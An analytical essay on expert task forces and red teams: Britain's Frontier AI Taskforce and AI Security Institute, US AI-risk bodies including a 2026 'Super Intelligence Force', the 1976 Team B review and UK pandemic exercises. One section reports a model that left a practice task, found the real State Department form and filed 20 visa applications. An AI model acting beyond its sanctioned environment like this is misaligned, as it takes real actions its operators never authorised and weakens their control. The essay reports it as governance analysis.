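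Hogarth tracked progress by adding up the researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total passed 50 after 11 weeks and, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), reached 150 by 30 October. This shows that the government could recruit experienced researchers, which some in the industry had doubted, but it doesn't measure what the team found. The researchers could still share a blind spot if most of their experience came from the same few laboratories.

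The recruits came from companies, universities and non-profit research groups. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford. Other researchers had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft, and Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led work on governance. Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on the social harms of AI, had led a large public event for finding flaws in AI models. Hogarth said his hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, because it could not match what companies paid.

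Two of the first seven members of the advisory board were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Three worked in national security, among them Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The others were Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was helping to prepare the government's AI summit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations. Among them, ARC Evals tested models for dangerous abilities, Trail of Bits specialised in computer security, and the Collective Intelligence Project worked on social evaluations.

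The membership was therefore more clearly cross-sectoral than in either American case, but less varied intellectually than the list of employers suggests. ARC Evals, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety all belonged to a fairly small community that already worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Its members are likely to notice a dangerous ability in a model, but they may have little idea how a hospital or a bank would use the model. Stokes-Lampard could speak for hospitals, but nobody on the initial board came from a bank, a power company or another business that would have to defend itself against attacks using AI.

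### Insight and conflicts of interest

Researchers from AI companies know how those companies test their models and what the tests leave out. Heidy Khlaaf, for instance, who was to lead the work with Trail of Bits, had run the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes software, while at OpenAI. People like her can reasonably be expected to produce better tests. But the progress reports describe the staff's backgrounds without identifying a flaw that only someone from industry could have found, so the evidence that industry experience gave them useful insight is indirect.

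The same connections created possible conflicts of interest. ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic and had reason to stay on good terms with them. Christiano, who advised the Taskforce, had co-founded the organisation that ARC Evals was then part of. Computer Weekly described Hogarth as an angel investor. A chair with investments in AI might understand the industry well but could also profit from its growth.

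The Taskforce applied its department's normal policy on conflicts of interest and the government's rules on jobs taken after public service. Neither of its progress reports lists the interests of the chair, staff or advisers. Neither report shows any sign that these interests affected a finding, but a reader could not have checked. A public register of interests would have cost little and been more useful than excluding everyone with ties to industry, which would have removed much of the expertise.

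Dependence on the companies was probably a bigger problem than any one person's investments. In June 2023 several large AI companies promised the Taskforce early and deeper access to their models. Hogarth reported the commitment in September, but at the end of October his team was still working with the companies "to secure" that access. Because the promise was voluntary, the Taskforce relied on the companies' goodwill. Testers in that position have a reason to be careful about what they publish, even if they have no financial stake in the companies.

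### From a task force to a permanent institute

The Taskforce prepared its first results for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which began on 1 November 2023. These were ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Hogarth hoped they would raise awareness of the risks and of the need for coordinated action. Demonstrations can make a risk easier to understand, but researchers choose them because they work, so they are weaker evidence than a test that could have failed to show the risk.

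By then the government had already made its main decision about the Taskforce. On 26 October Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to continue its work, and on 2 November the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee chair that the Taskforce was moving into "a more permanent structure" (*UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan 2023). Ministers may have seen early results in private, but the public demonstrations cannot have caused a decision announced six days earlier. The government more likely acted because the Taskforce had hired successfully and because Britain wanted something to announce at an upcoming summit.

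The Taskforce can claim a larger part in the decision to establish Isambard-AI, a supercomputer on which Taskforce researchers would be able to run larger experiments. It supported the department and the University of Bristol in setting up the machine. At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety and agreed to an international review of the science. The Taskforce had helped prepare the summit, but so had diplomats and ministers, who had contacted more than 30 countries.

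Becoming permanent helped the Institute recruit. In the *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) announced that it had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. Geoffrey Irving had joined from Google DeepMind and Chris Summerfield from Oxford. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report*, the technical team soon passed 30, Leung became chief technology officer, and the Institute released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. The release matters for independence because outsiders need the tools to rerun a test.

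On 14 February 2025 the Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the Institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A narrower mandate is easier to carry out well, but bias is the kind of social harm Chowdhury had joined to study, and ministers dropped it without any published finding that it was less dangerous than they had thought.

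### Measuring how fast AI improves at hacking

A permanent institute can repeat a measurement and find that its earlier estimate was wrong, as happened with how quickly AI models were getting better at cyber-attacks.

The measure is called a time horizon. Testers collect cyber tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and using it to break in, and estimate how long each would take a human expert. They then run a model on the tasks and work out the task length at which it succeeds at a fixed rate, say 80 per cent. If that length is two hours, so is the model's time horizon, even if the model finishes the work in minutes.

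When testers plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates, they can estimate a doubling time. If the horizon is now H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it will be:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025 the Institute estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. In May it reported that two new models had substantially exceeded both trends.

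The difference is large enough to make a plan fail. A doubling time of 8 months means the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year, while 4.7 months means it grows almost sixfold. Suppose a security team expects to be safe until models can complete 16-hour tasks, and the best model today can complete one-hour tasks. Four doublings would take 32 months on the older estimate and less than 19 on the newer one. If the team needs two years to replace its old computers, it would finish in time only if the older estimate held.

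However, the estimate is fragile because it rests on only a few leading models. Suppose that three models released 8 months apart have horizons of one, two and four hours, which gives a doubling time of 8 months. Four months later, a fourth model reaches 16 hours. Fitting a line to all four, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, gives a doubling time of about 5.5 months, so a single model has shortened the estimate by almost a third. The trend may have become steeper, or there may have been one unusual jump, and two models that beat the trend are too few to tell which.

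If testers overestimate how long every task takes a human by half, each horizon rises by half but the doubling time stays the same. If they overestimate only the longest tasks, which fewer experts have time to attempt, progress will look faster than it is. Once a model solves nearly every task in the collection, testers also have to guess how far its abilities extend beyond the longest one. A model may also solve more tasks when testers allow it more computing, since it can keep trying.

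A long horizon also doesn't show that a model can attack a real bank, since tests usually have a clear goal and no defenders who notice the intrusion and respond. But a criminal can try thousands of targets and needs only one to be badly protected, so a model with a low success rate in tests could still be dangerous.

Despite these weaknesses, this is a good example of detecting a false assumption. The Institute had given a specific figure and date, and new models proved it wrong within months. No result could have disproved a warning that AI "could" soon improve at hacking. But the failed assumption was the Institute's own extrapolation, which it could revise itself. To show that the finding changed plans elsewhere, a department would need to publish a plan that depended on the older figure, such as a timetable for replacing insecure systems, and then bring the dates forward.

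### The TRAINS Taskforce

In November 2024 the US government formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring together expertise from across its agencies. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, chaired it. The initial members came from the Department of Defense (including the National Security Agency), the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), and the National Institutes of Health. They were to develop tests and assess risks together in fields such as nuclear security, biology and computer security.

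The members came from different disciplines within one sector. This design had a practical advantage over the British one for the most sensitive questions. To judge whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is dangerously accurate, the tester has to know the right answer, and in most countries only people with security clearance do. Excluding company staff also avoided the most direct conflicts of interest, but it meant the members knew less about how companies train their models and which safeguards they can change quickly.

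The results of such tests may have to stay secret, so a lack of public findings would reveal little about the Taskforce's work. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to attribute any government decision to the Taskforce. The institute that chaired it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives NIST's centre another name, with "super intelligence" in place of "AI". All three bodies had taken part in TRAINS, but they issued this guidance under their own names. The agencies evidently still cooperate on AI, though this doesn't establish that the Taskforce is still active.

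### The Super Intelligence Force

President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a few days after an executive order adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Trump told it to keep America ahead in the technology and to protect the interests of Americans. These aims can conflict, for example when a safety test would delay a new model, and Trump did not say which should take priority.

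The White House released few details, but American newspapers obtained a copy of the charter. According to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*, which relays a Deutsche Welle report, the Force is to study threats to sectors such as water, energy, finance and transport, and to recommend changes in the law. It may consider requiring AI laboratories to notify the government when a security breach occurs or someone bypasses a model's safeguards. Its report to the president must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the consequences of overregulation.

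All four leaders are federal officials. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names Clayton's vice chairs as Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside the government. None of the eight is an AI researcher by profession.

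Trump said the Force would also reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). These groups would be consulted, but they would not be members or write the findings. The Force brings together several parts of government, but it is not the "diverse, cross-sectoral" group of experts that the World Economic Forum's council had in mind.

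Several leaders have business experience. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* records that Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in AI, and that Michael was chief business officer of Uber. Clayton spent more than two decades at a law firm, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and later chaired the board of Apollo Global Management, an investment company, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. These careers should help the Force understand how investors pressure AI companies, but they are less useful for judging whether a safety test is any good. Whether Kupor's past creates a conflict of interest depends mostly on what he still owns and whether he takes part in decisions affecting his former firm's investments.

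The Force depends heavily on powers that its leaders already have. For instance, Ferguson's commission can investigate companies, and the Pentagon can decide what it buys. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Her concern is reasonable, since a later president could abolish the Force as easily as Trump created it.

### The first case and the first meeting

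The Force's first case began with a test in which Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported this to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

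The episode disproved the assumption, which a tester might easily make, that a model given a practice task will stay within the practice environment. The Force did not detect this error, because events had already exposed it. Its leaders responded by demanding that companies disclose such incidents immediately and warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

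The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that this started a 120-day period, which ends on 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The Force is not an expert inquiry, but this assessment could become one. Its value will depend on whether the council includes people with no stake in the companies, and on whether it examines the administration's own beliefs, such as that more regulation would make America lose its lead over China. The Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

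Michael took charge of designing a system through which laboratories would warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance on some of the same problems. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, from monitoring for unexpected activity to notifying the government. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The visa applications would probably qualify, depending on what counts as "significant". A successful jailbreak by a criminal would not, so Michael's system will need a broader definition.

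It will also need to give companies a reason to be honest. The Force plans a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection that includes the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The Justice Department has also formed a task force of its own officials, which will organise criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force (Bracewell, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). A company's lawyers may reasonably worry that a report sent to Michael will end up with a prosecutor. Threatening a company that has just reported itself could add to that worry. The government could reduce the problem by promising lighter treatment for prompt and complete reports, while still punishing concealment.

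Six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump in September, and their representatives met members of the Force on 3 December. They agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. These deadlines are more specific than the accord's pledges, and anyone can check whether the companies meet them. They are the clearest change linked to the Force so far, but they are commitments by the companies, and no government rule changed.

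After a run of failures grounded flights nationwide and disrupted banks and Microsoft's services, Clayton told Congress on 18 November that these were separate outages caused by maintenance and technical changes, and that nobody had coordinated them. That day Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called on Trump and Clayton to form "a dedicated red team of trained intelligence professionals" to challenge this assumption and report to Congress by 1 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

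Schumer's request specified the belief to test, the date and who would read the findings, which is more than any of the three task forces' mandates did. His choice of members was weaker, because intelligence professionals would be challenging a conclusion that the head of the American intelligence community had just defended in public. They might also know less about the likely causes than network engineers, since aviation officials had traced one nationwide halt to newly installed routers that flooded their own network. A better team would have included engineers from outside the government and reported to someone other than Clayton.

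## Team B: outside experts review a US intelligence estimate, 1976

In 1976 the CIA let outside experts challenge one of its most important judgements, about how strong Soviet nuclear forces would become and what Soviet leaders wanted them for. The organisers called the government's analysts the A Team and the challengers the B Team. There were three B Teams, but "Team B" usually means the one that studied Soviet objectives and caused most of the controversy.

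### Why the president's advisers wanted a competing analysis

A National Intelligence Estimate is the joint view of the US intelligence agencies on one subject. The annual estimate 11-3/8 covered Soviet forces for intercontinental nuclear war. Senator Gary Hart wrote in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) that the estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars in defence spending.

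Earlier estimates had been too low. In 1964 the agencies saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted as many intercontinental missiles as the United States, but in 1968 they expected the Soviet Union to take the lead soon. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused the CIA of chronically underestimating Soviet forces. That year's estimate said the Soviets probably wanted at least equality and, if possible, "some degree of strategic advantage", according to a publisher's description on Biblio. Both sides therefore accepted that the Soviets would like to be ahead, but disagreed about how hard they were trying and what they would do with the lead.

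The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed intelligence for President Gerald Ford, sided with the critics. In August 1975 it proposed a "competitive analysis". William Colby, the director of central intelligence, with the agencies' unanimous support, asked the board to look first at the estimate the agencies were then writing. The board reviewed it, found weaknesses, and asked for a competitive analysis again in April 1976. An internal CIA memo, *PFIAB Study*, urged colleagues not to be "unduly defensive", but warned that a competing group would be hard to accommodate without "prostituting" the intelligence process. George Bush, who had replaced Colby, approved the draft rules on 26 May with the note "Let her fly!! OK."

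### The three panels

Cherne, the board's chairman, sent Bush the rules in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. Bush would choose three issues with the president's national security adviser, and would choose each panel's members with the board's committee on estimates. Members could come from inside or outside the government, as long as they knew the subject and were not working on the estimate. They would see all the same information as the A Team and finish their drafts at the same time as the A Team. The two sides would then exchange drafts, meet, revise, and comment on each other's work in writing. Cherne wrote twice that the discussions should not aim at compromise or consensus.

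The issues under review were Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives, according to Fandom's *Team B*. Equal access to data was a sensible rule for a red team because it prevents either side from winning an argument just by knowing a secret. The ban on compromise was also sensible because it protects dissent.

The organisers deliberately chose people "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat" than the agencies did, according to the objectives panel's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976). Cherne's letter had not asked for members with a particular opinion. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the ten-member panel. Its other members included Paul Nitze, a veteran defence official; Daniel Graham, a retired general; and Paul Wolfowitz of the government's arms control agency.

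The question had also narrowed. Cherne's letter asked for "possible alternative descriptions, explanations and judgments", but the panel's mandate was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates suggested. Able advocates can make a good case for many propositions, so a yes would reveal little. Nobody had asked the panel whether an equally good case could be made for less ambitious aims. The panel had 12 weeks, which it called insufficient in its report.

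The panels met the A Team formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence criticised the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents. It also found that the objectives panel had spent much of its effort criticising old estimates, although the board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the new one. Nobody supervised the panel closely enough to prevent this.

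### The technical panels

The Senate committee found the technical discussions "the most rewarding". Both sides gave ground, and the outsiders made a constructive contribution.

Missile accuracy illustrates why this was easier. Engineers measure it by the radius within which half of the warheads land. Against a hardened target such as an underground missile silo, a common approximation is:

destructive power = yield^(2/3) ÷ radius²

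Halving the radius quadruples the result, the same effect as making the warhead eight times more powerful. A modest error about accuracy could therefore change the estimate of whether American missiles would survive a first strike. The 1975 estimate already considered their vulnerability a possible problem for the early 1980s. Satellites could not photograph Soviet intentions, but both sides knew how to measure accuracy, and specialists could say which test data would settle a disagreement about it.

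The Senate committee praised the technical panels but did not judge whose estimates were right. Its praise is evidence that the panels improved the discussion, but not that their figures were more accurate.

### The charge of mirror-imaging

The objectives panel mainly accused the analysts of mirror-imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. It argued that satellites and listening devices supplied plenty of facts about weapons but few about motives. Analysts had to assume some Soviet purpose to interpret those facts and, in the panel's view, tended to mirror-image when they left that purpose unstated.

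Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide. On this view, called mutual assured destruction, a country needs enough weapons to retaliate after an attack and gains little from having more. Analysts who believed that Soviet leaders agreed would expect them to slow their buildup once they reached parity. Team B argued that Soviet military writers treated nuclear weapons as one instrument of policy among many, and wrote about fighting and winning a nuclear war. If Soviet leaders shared that view, they might keep building weapons after reaching parity.

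The estimates depended on this assumption, and the panel had evidence that analysts had not examined it properly. For example, the estimates repeatedly claimed that competition from the civilian economy restrained Soviet military spending. The panel found well-documented disputes between branches of the Soviet military, but no such evidence that the military competed with consumers for resources. It also noticed that the 1967 estimate emphasised the cost of Soviet missile defences, and that this argument faded over the next five years as American policy on missile defence changed, without any apparent new evidence. The panel suspected political influence, though it admitted its case was circumstantial.

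The Senate committee partly agreed with Team B, finding the 1976 estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives "too brief to be useful". The criticism remains valuable even if Team B was wrong about what Soviet leaders wanted.

### The assumption that replaced it

The panel could have shown that analysts lacked evidence for a belief without proving the opposite. But it claimed that "all the evidence" pointed to an undeviating Soviet commitment to global domination. It concluded that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be won and might well expect to gain enough superiority within ten years to challenge vital Western interests directly.

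Team B then interpreted ambiguous evidence to fit its assumptions. The table compares its interpretations with those in the official estimates, and gives an observation that could have helped decide between them.

| Evidence | Official estimates | The panel | A useful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders backed down in crises | They were cautious | They were waiting until they were stronger | Did they take more risks against the US after reaching parity? |
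| They built shelters and trained civilians | Defences could not prevent massive casualties | They were preparing to survive and win a nuclear war | How many city dwellers could reach a shelter in time? |
| The new Backfire bomber could refuel in the air, but few tankers existed | It was mainly for use against Europe and China | It was for use against the United States as well | Did crews train for long missions, and did the tanker fleet grow? |
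| Nobody had seen a new system for finding submarines | Success was unlikely within ten years | The Soviets might already have deployed one | Did Soviet forces keep finding American submarines? |

The panel attempted the first test itself, citing Soviet threats to intervene in the Middle East in 1973 and Soviet support for one side in Angola. These actions are consistent with growing confidence, but also with opportunism, which the official estimates had already allowed for.

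The report is weakest on submarines. Soviet researchers had spent heavily on detecting submarines by means other than sound. The panel found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand" and wrote that the implication "could be" that one was already in operation. The simpler explanation is that the research had not succeeded.

Suppose the chance that a secret system exists is p, and the chance that American intelligence would have noticed it is d. If intelligence finds nothing, and false sightings never occur, the chance becomes:

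p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

If p is 0.5 and d is 0.6, the chance that the system exists falls to about 0.29 after a search fails to find it. If the Soviets could hide the system perfectly, d is zero and the chance stays at 0.5. A failed search may be only weak evidence against the system, but it can never make the system more likely.

The panel had a stronger case when it objected to a confident ten-year forecast about research that the agencies poorly understood. But it misdescribed that forecast as implying a zero probability of success, when the estimate's words were "little potential".

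Team B's members also interpreted Soviet statements in a way that made their own view hard to disprove. They treated what Soviet leaders told their own people as a guide to policy, and anything contrary that the leaders told Westerners privately as an attempt to influence foreign opinion. Such deception was possible, but analysts who interpret statements this way need some independent means of identifying deception.

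Another plausible explanation was that Soviet leaders both feared nuclear war and prepared to fight it because they did not trust deterrence to last. A panel with a wider range of opinion might have developed this view and told readers that there was not yet enough evidence to choose between the explanations. Team B instead replaced one untested assumption with another and expressed more confidence in the new one than the evidence supported.

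### What later evidence supports

In May 1976, just before the exercise began, the CIA doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending but left its estimate of Soviet weapons unchanged, according to the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, told Ford that the agency had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that "it makes no difference in their force strength".

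The panel cited the new figure as proof that Soviet leaders put the military first. That was reasonable, because the figure showed that they had accepted a much heavier burden than the agencies had thought. But it also meant that each weapon cost the Soviet economy about twice as much as analysts had believed, which should have made the panel less certain that the economy would impose no limits "in the foreseeable future".

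The panel's forecast for the Backfire bomber was specific enough to check. In 1976, when just over 20 were in service, the panel expected perhaps 500 by early 1984. That would have required building almost 70 a year. At the signing of the SALT II arms treaty in 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev assured President Jimmy Carter that production would not exceed 30 a year. At that rate, the total would have been about 230 by early 1984.

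The panel also thought that insecurity played a far smaller part in Soviet thinking than Americans supposed. According to The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?*, a later official review of the tensions of 1983 concluded that Soviet leaders had genuinely feared war. The review also criticised judgements about Soviet intentions that had little intelligence to support them. This is evidence against the panel's view, but fear in 1983, after several years of worsening relations, does not prove that fear had driven the build-up of the 1960s.

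Mikhail Gorbachev's decisions are stronger evidence. In 1987 he signed a treaty to destroy the SS-20, a mobile missile that the panel had feared the Soviets would convert to reach America. In 1988 he announced large cuts in the army, partly to relieve the economy, though the panel had seen no reason to think that Soviet leaders wanted to move resources to civilians. His choices show that the Soviet system allowed aims to change. The panel had described a commitment unbroken since 1917, which gave readers little reason to expect such a change. Because Gorbachev came to power nine years after the panel wrote, his choices do not reveal what Brezhnev wanted in 1976.

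### The dispute over membership

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome of the review of Soviet objectives. Hart called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an effort to force a bleaker estimate.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection. He argued that it made sense to pick people who disagreed with the earlier estimates, since the panel's purpose was to find out why those estimates had been misleading. He said a similar exercise in 1962 might have used sceptics of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Senator Malcolm Wallop added that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate, which the committee had declined to do.

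Moynihan was right that a red team does not have to be neutral. Team B's members were sincere dissenters, the kind that was most stimulating in Nemeth's experiments, and they noticed weaknesses that the agencies had tolerated for years. But they were independent only of the people who wrote the estimate, not of the conclusion the board favoured. That made them useful for finding flaws but much less suited to writing a replacement estimate. Adding a second panel of outsiders who thought the estimates too alarming, with the same data and deadline, would have kept the benefit and exposed more of the first panel's assumptions.

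### Influence on the estimate and on policy

The CIA's list of *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates the panel's report to 1 December 1976 and the official estimate to 21 December. Bush and Cherne had told participants to keep the exercise secret, but details reached the *New York Times* by 26 December. In early January, Gil's *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals Causes Controversy Among Observers* reported press accounts that the new estimate described the Soviets as seeking superiority, whereas earlier ones had described them as seeking parity. According to those accounts, the outsiders were largely responsible for the change.

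These accounts exaggerated the change. The 1974 estimate had already mentioned an advantage, and the 1975 estimate had raised the question of whether the Soviets wanted "some form of strategic nuclear superiority". The Senate committee rejected a press claim that the panel had turned the estimate around "180 degrees". Even Wallop, who supported the panel, complained that the 1976 estimate still measured both sides' forces by the standard of mutual assured destruction. The exercise may have strengthened a change already under way, but the agencies did not adopt the panel's central argument.

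The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) gives the panel more credit, stating that its report changed how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. This account's list of the mistakes the panel identified closely follows the panel's own, so the account is better evidence of the report's lasting reputation than of its effect inside the agency.

The leaks make the effect on policy harder to judge. They gave the public a garbled version of the argument before anyone could check it, and Hart thought they unfairly damaged confidence in earlier estimates. In February 1978 Moynihan wrote that the panel's view had gone "from heresy to respectability" in Washington. In *Team B*, an article written ten years after the exercise, Pipes connected it with the American turn away from mutual assured destruction. But the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and Ronald Reagan's election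 a year later would have pushed policy in the same direction. Members also gained influence by taking office. Pipes joined Reagan's National Security Council staff in 1981, and Nitze became an arms negotiator. The board that had asked for the exercise had less chance to follow up, because Carter abolished the board in early 1977.

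## Pandemic exercises and red teams in the United Kingdom, 2016–2026

Team B had to argue with analysts who rejected much of what it said. British officials, by contrast, found and recorded serious weaknesses in their own plans when they rehearsed epidemics in 2016, but many remained when Covid-19 arrived in January 2020.

*Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives the fullest account of these exercises. Heather Hallett, a former judge, chairs the Inquiry, which can compel officials to hand over documents and give evidence. Her report lists 13 key exercises between 2003 and 2018, which repeatedly exposed problems with testing, tracing, isolation, border controls, and spare capacity in health and social care. An exercise on SARS in June 2003 had already pointed to contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment and the need for a care homes strategy.

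### Exercise Alice

In February 2016 the Department of Health ran Exercise Alice to see how England would cope with a large outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a deadly coronavirus disease. The scenario began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. The participants were staff from the department, NHS England and Public Health England, which was then the national public health agency. Wales and Scotland sent observers.

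The participants wanted to know how South Korea had handled its own MERS outbreak a year earlier, when it quarantined about 17,000 people and checked temperatures at the border. They debated whether England should force people who might be infected to isolate or only ask them to, whether it could put them in hotels, and whether the law allowed any of this. One suggestion was to ask people to stay at home and have health specialists contact them every day.

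The exercise was a useful discussion of a problem that the whole country would face four years later, and it produced 12 actions. They included a test for MERS with a plan to expand testing capacity, a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak, and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The department was supposed to allocate the actions but never did. Christopher Wormald, its most senior official, told the Inquiry that it had pursued some of them in part. The department did not produce the South Korean paper or plan for quarantine. It also suspended separate work on quarantine methods in East Asia to free staff for other work, and had not resumed it by 2020.

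In September 2020 the department conceded that a fuller understanding of Asian responses might have led it to start building testing systems earlier. A briefing paper alone would not have provided the laboratories. South Korea had responded to MERS by adding isolation beds and developing a network of public and private laboratories that could expand testing quickly. Copying these measures would have been expensive for Britain, but writing a paper about them would have cost almost nothing. Without the paper, ministers never had to decide whether the measures were worth the money.

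England's plans for dangerous new infections relied on outbreaks staying small. Alice could not test this assumption because the organisers had built it into the scenario. Public Health England thought of a few hundred cases as "large scale", and the exercise stopped at 50. If the organisers had let the number of cases double every week for another ten weeks, there would have been 51,200 cases and, at the same 13 contacts per case, 665,600 contacts, far too many for health specialists to phone every day. MERS spreads too poorly between people for this to be a realistic forecast, but a new disease might spread much better.

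### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus lasted three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from the Department of Health and 12 other departments, the devolved nations, the health services of England and Wales, six prisons and eight local resilience forums, which bring together the public services in an area. It centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario opened in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

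The official report concluded that the UK's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic" and set out 22 detailed lessons. Organisations were planning in isolation from each other. Participants relied on their memories of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which had been mild, instead of consulting the plans. The NHS intended to free hospital beds by moving patients into social care, but the exercise showed that social care could not expand enough to take them.

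During the exercise, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, the health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country, on the grounds that this would save more lives. He refused. As in Green's role-plays, putting someone in the situation showed what he would do. His refusal exposed a flaw in the plan, which had assumed that a health secretary would be willing to take this decision. Hunt thought that he was not usually the right person to take it, and officials then developed new protocols for such decisions.

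### How the main finding got lost

In February 2017 a ministerial sub-committee of the National Security Council met to discuss the risk of pandemic influenza. Theresa May, the prime minister, noted that it was the greatest risk the country faced. But nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Exercise Cygnus, that existing plans and capabilities were not good enough.

The sub-committee agreed that the government should consider encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. Covid-19 would later raise all of these issues. A new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, chaired jointly by officials from the Cabinet Office and the Department of Health, took on the follow-up work, but its April 2017 plan omitted all three proposals.

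The plan covered social care, excess deaths, staff absence and a draft emergency law, with a deadline of early 2018. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat, warned of "a lack of resource committed to the programme". In April 2018 ministers reported that much remained to be done and promised another update in early 2019. The board met in November 2018 and then did not meet for a year. It next met on 23 January 2020, after a discussion about how to "re-invigorate" it. The ministerial sub-committee it reported to had not met since February 2017.

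Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in July 2018, told the Inquiry that hearing about the board had reassured him because it was "a resourced structure to make it happen". An inactive board can therefore be worse than having no board, because it gives a minister a reason to stop asking questions.

Several witnesses blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal. When Hammond told the board in November 2018 that work on Yellowhammer was growing, the chair reminded members that prioritising it should not mean deprioritising other areas. With a fixed number of staff, other areas were bound to lose priority. But the board had already missed its deadline by then, so Brexit is a better explanation for why the board's work stopped than for why it was late.

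Yellowhammer also had benefits. Oliver Dowden, then a Cabinet Office minister, argued that it had left the country "match fit" for the pandemic because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy. These staff still needed plans to carry out, however. Other evidence to the Inquiry suggested that officials had learned more about supply chains and built up stocks of critical medicines.

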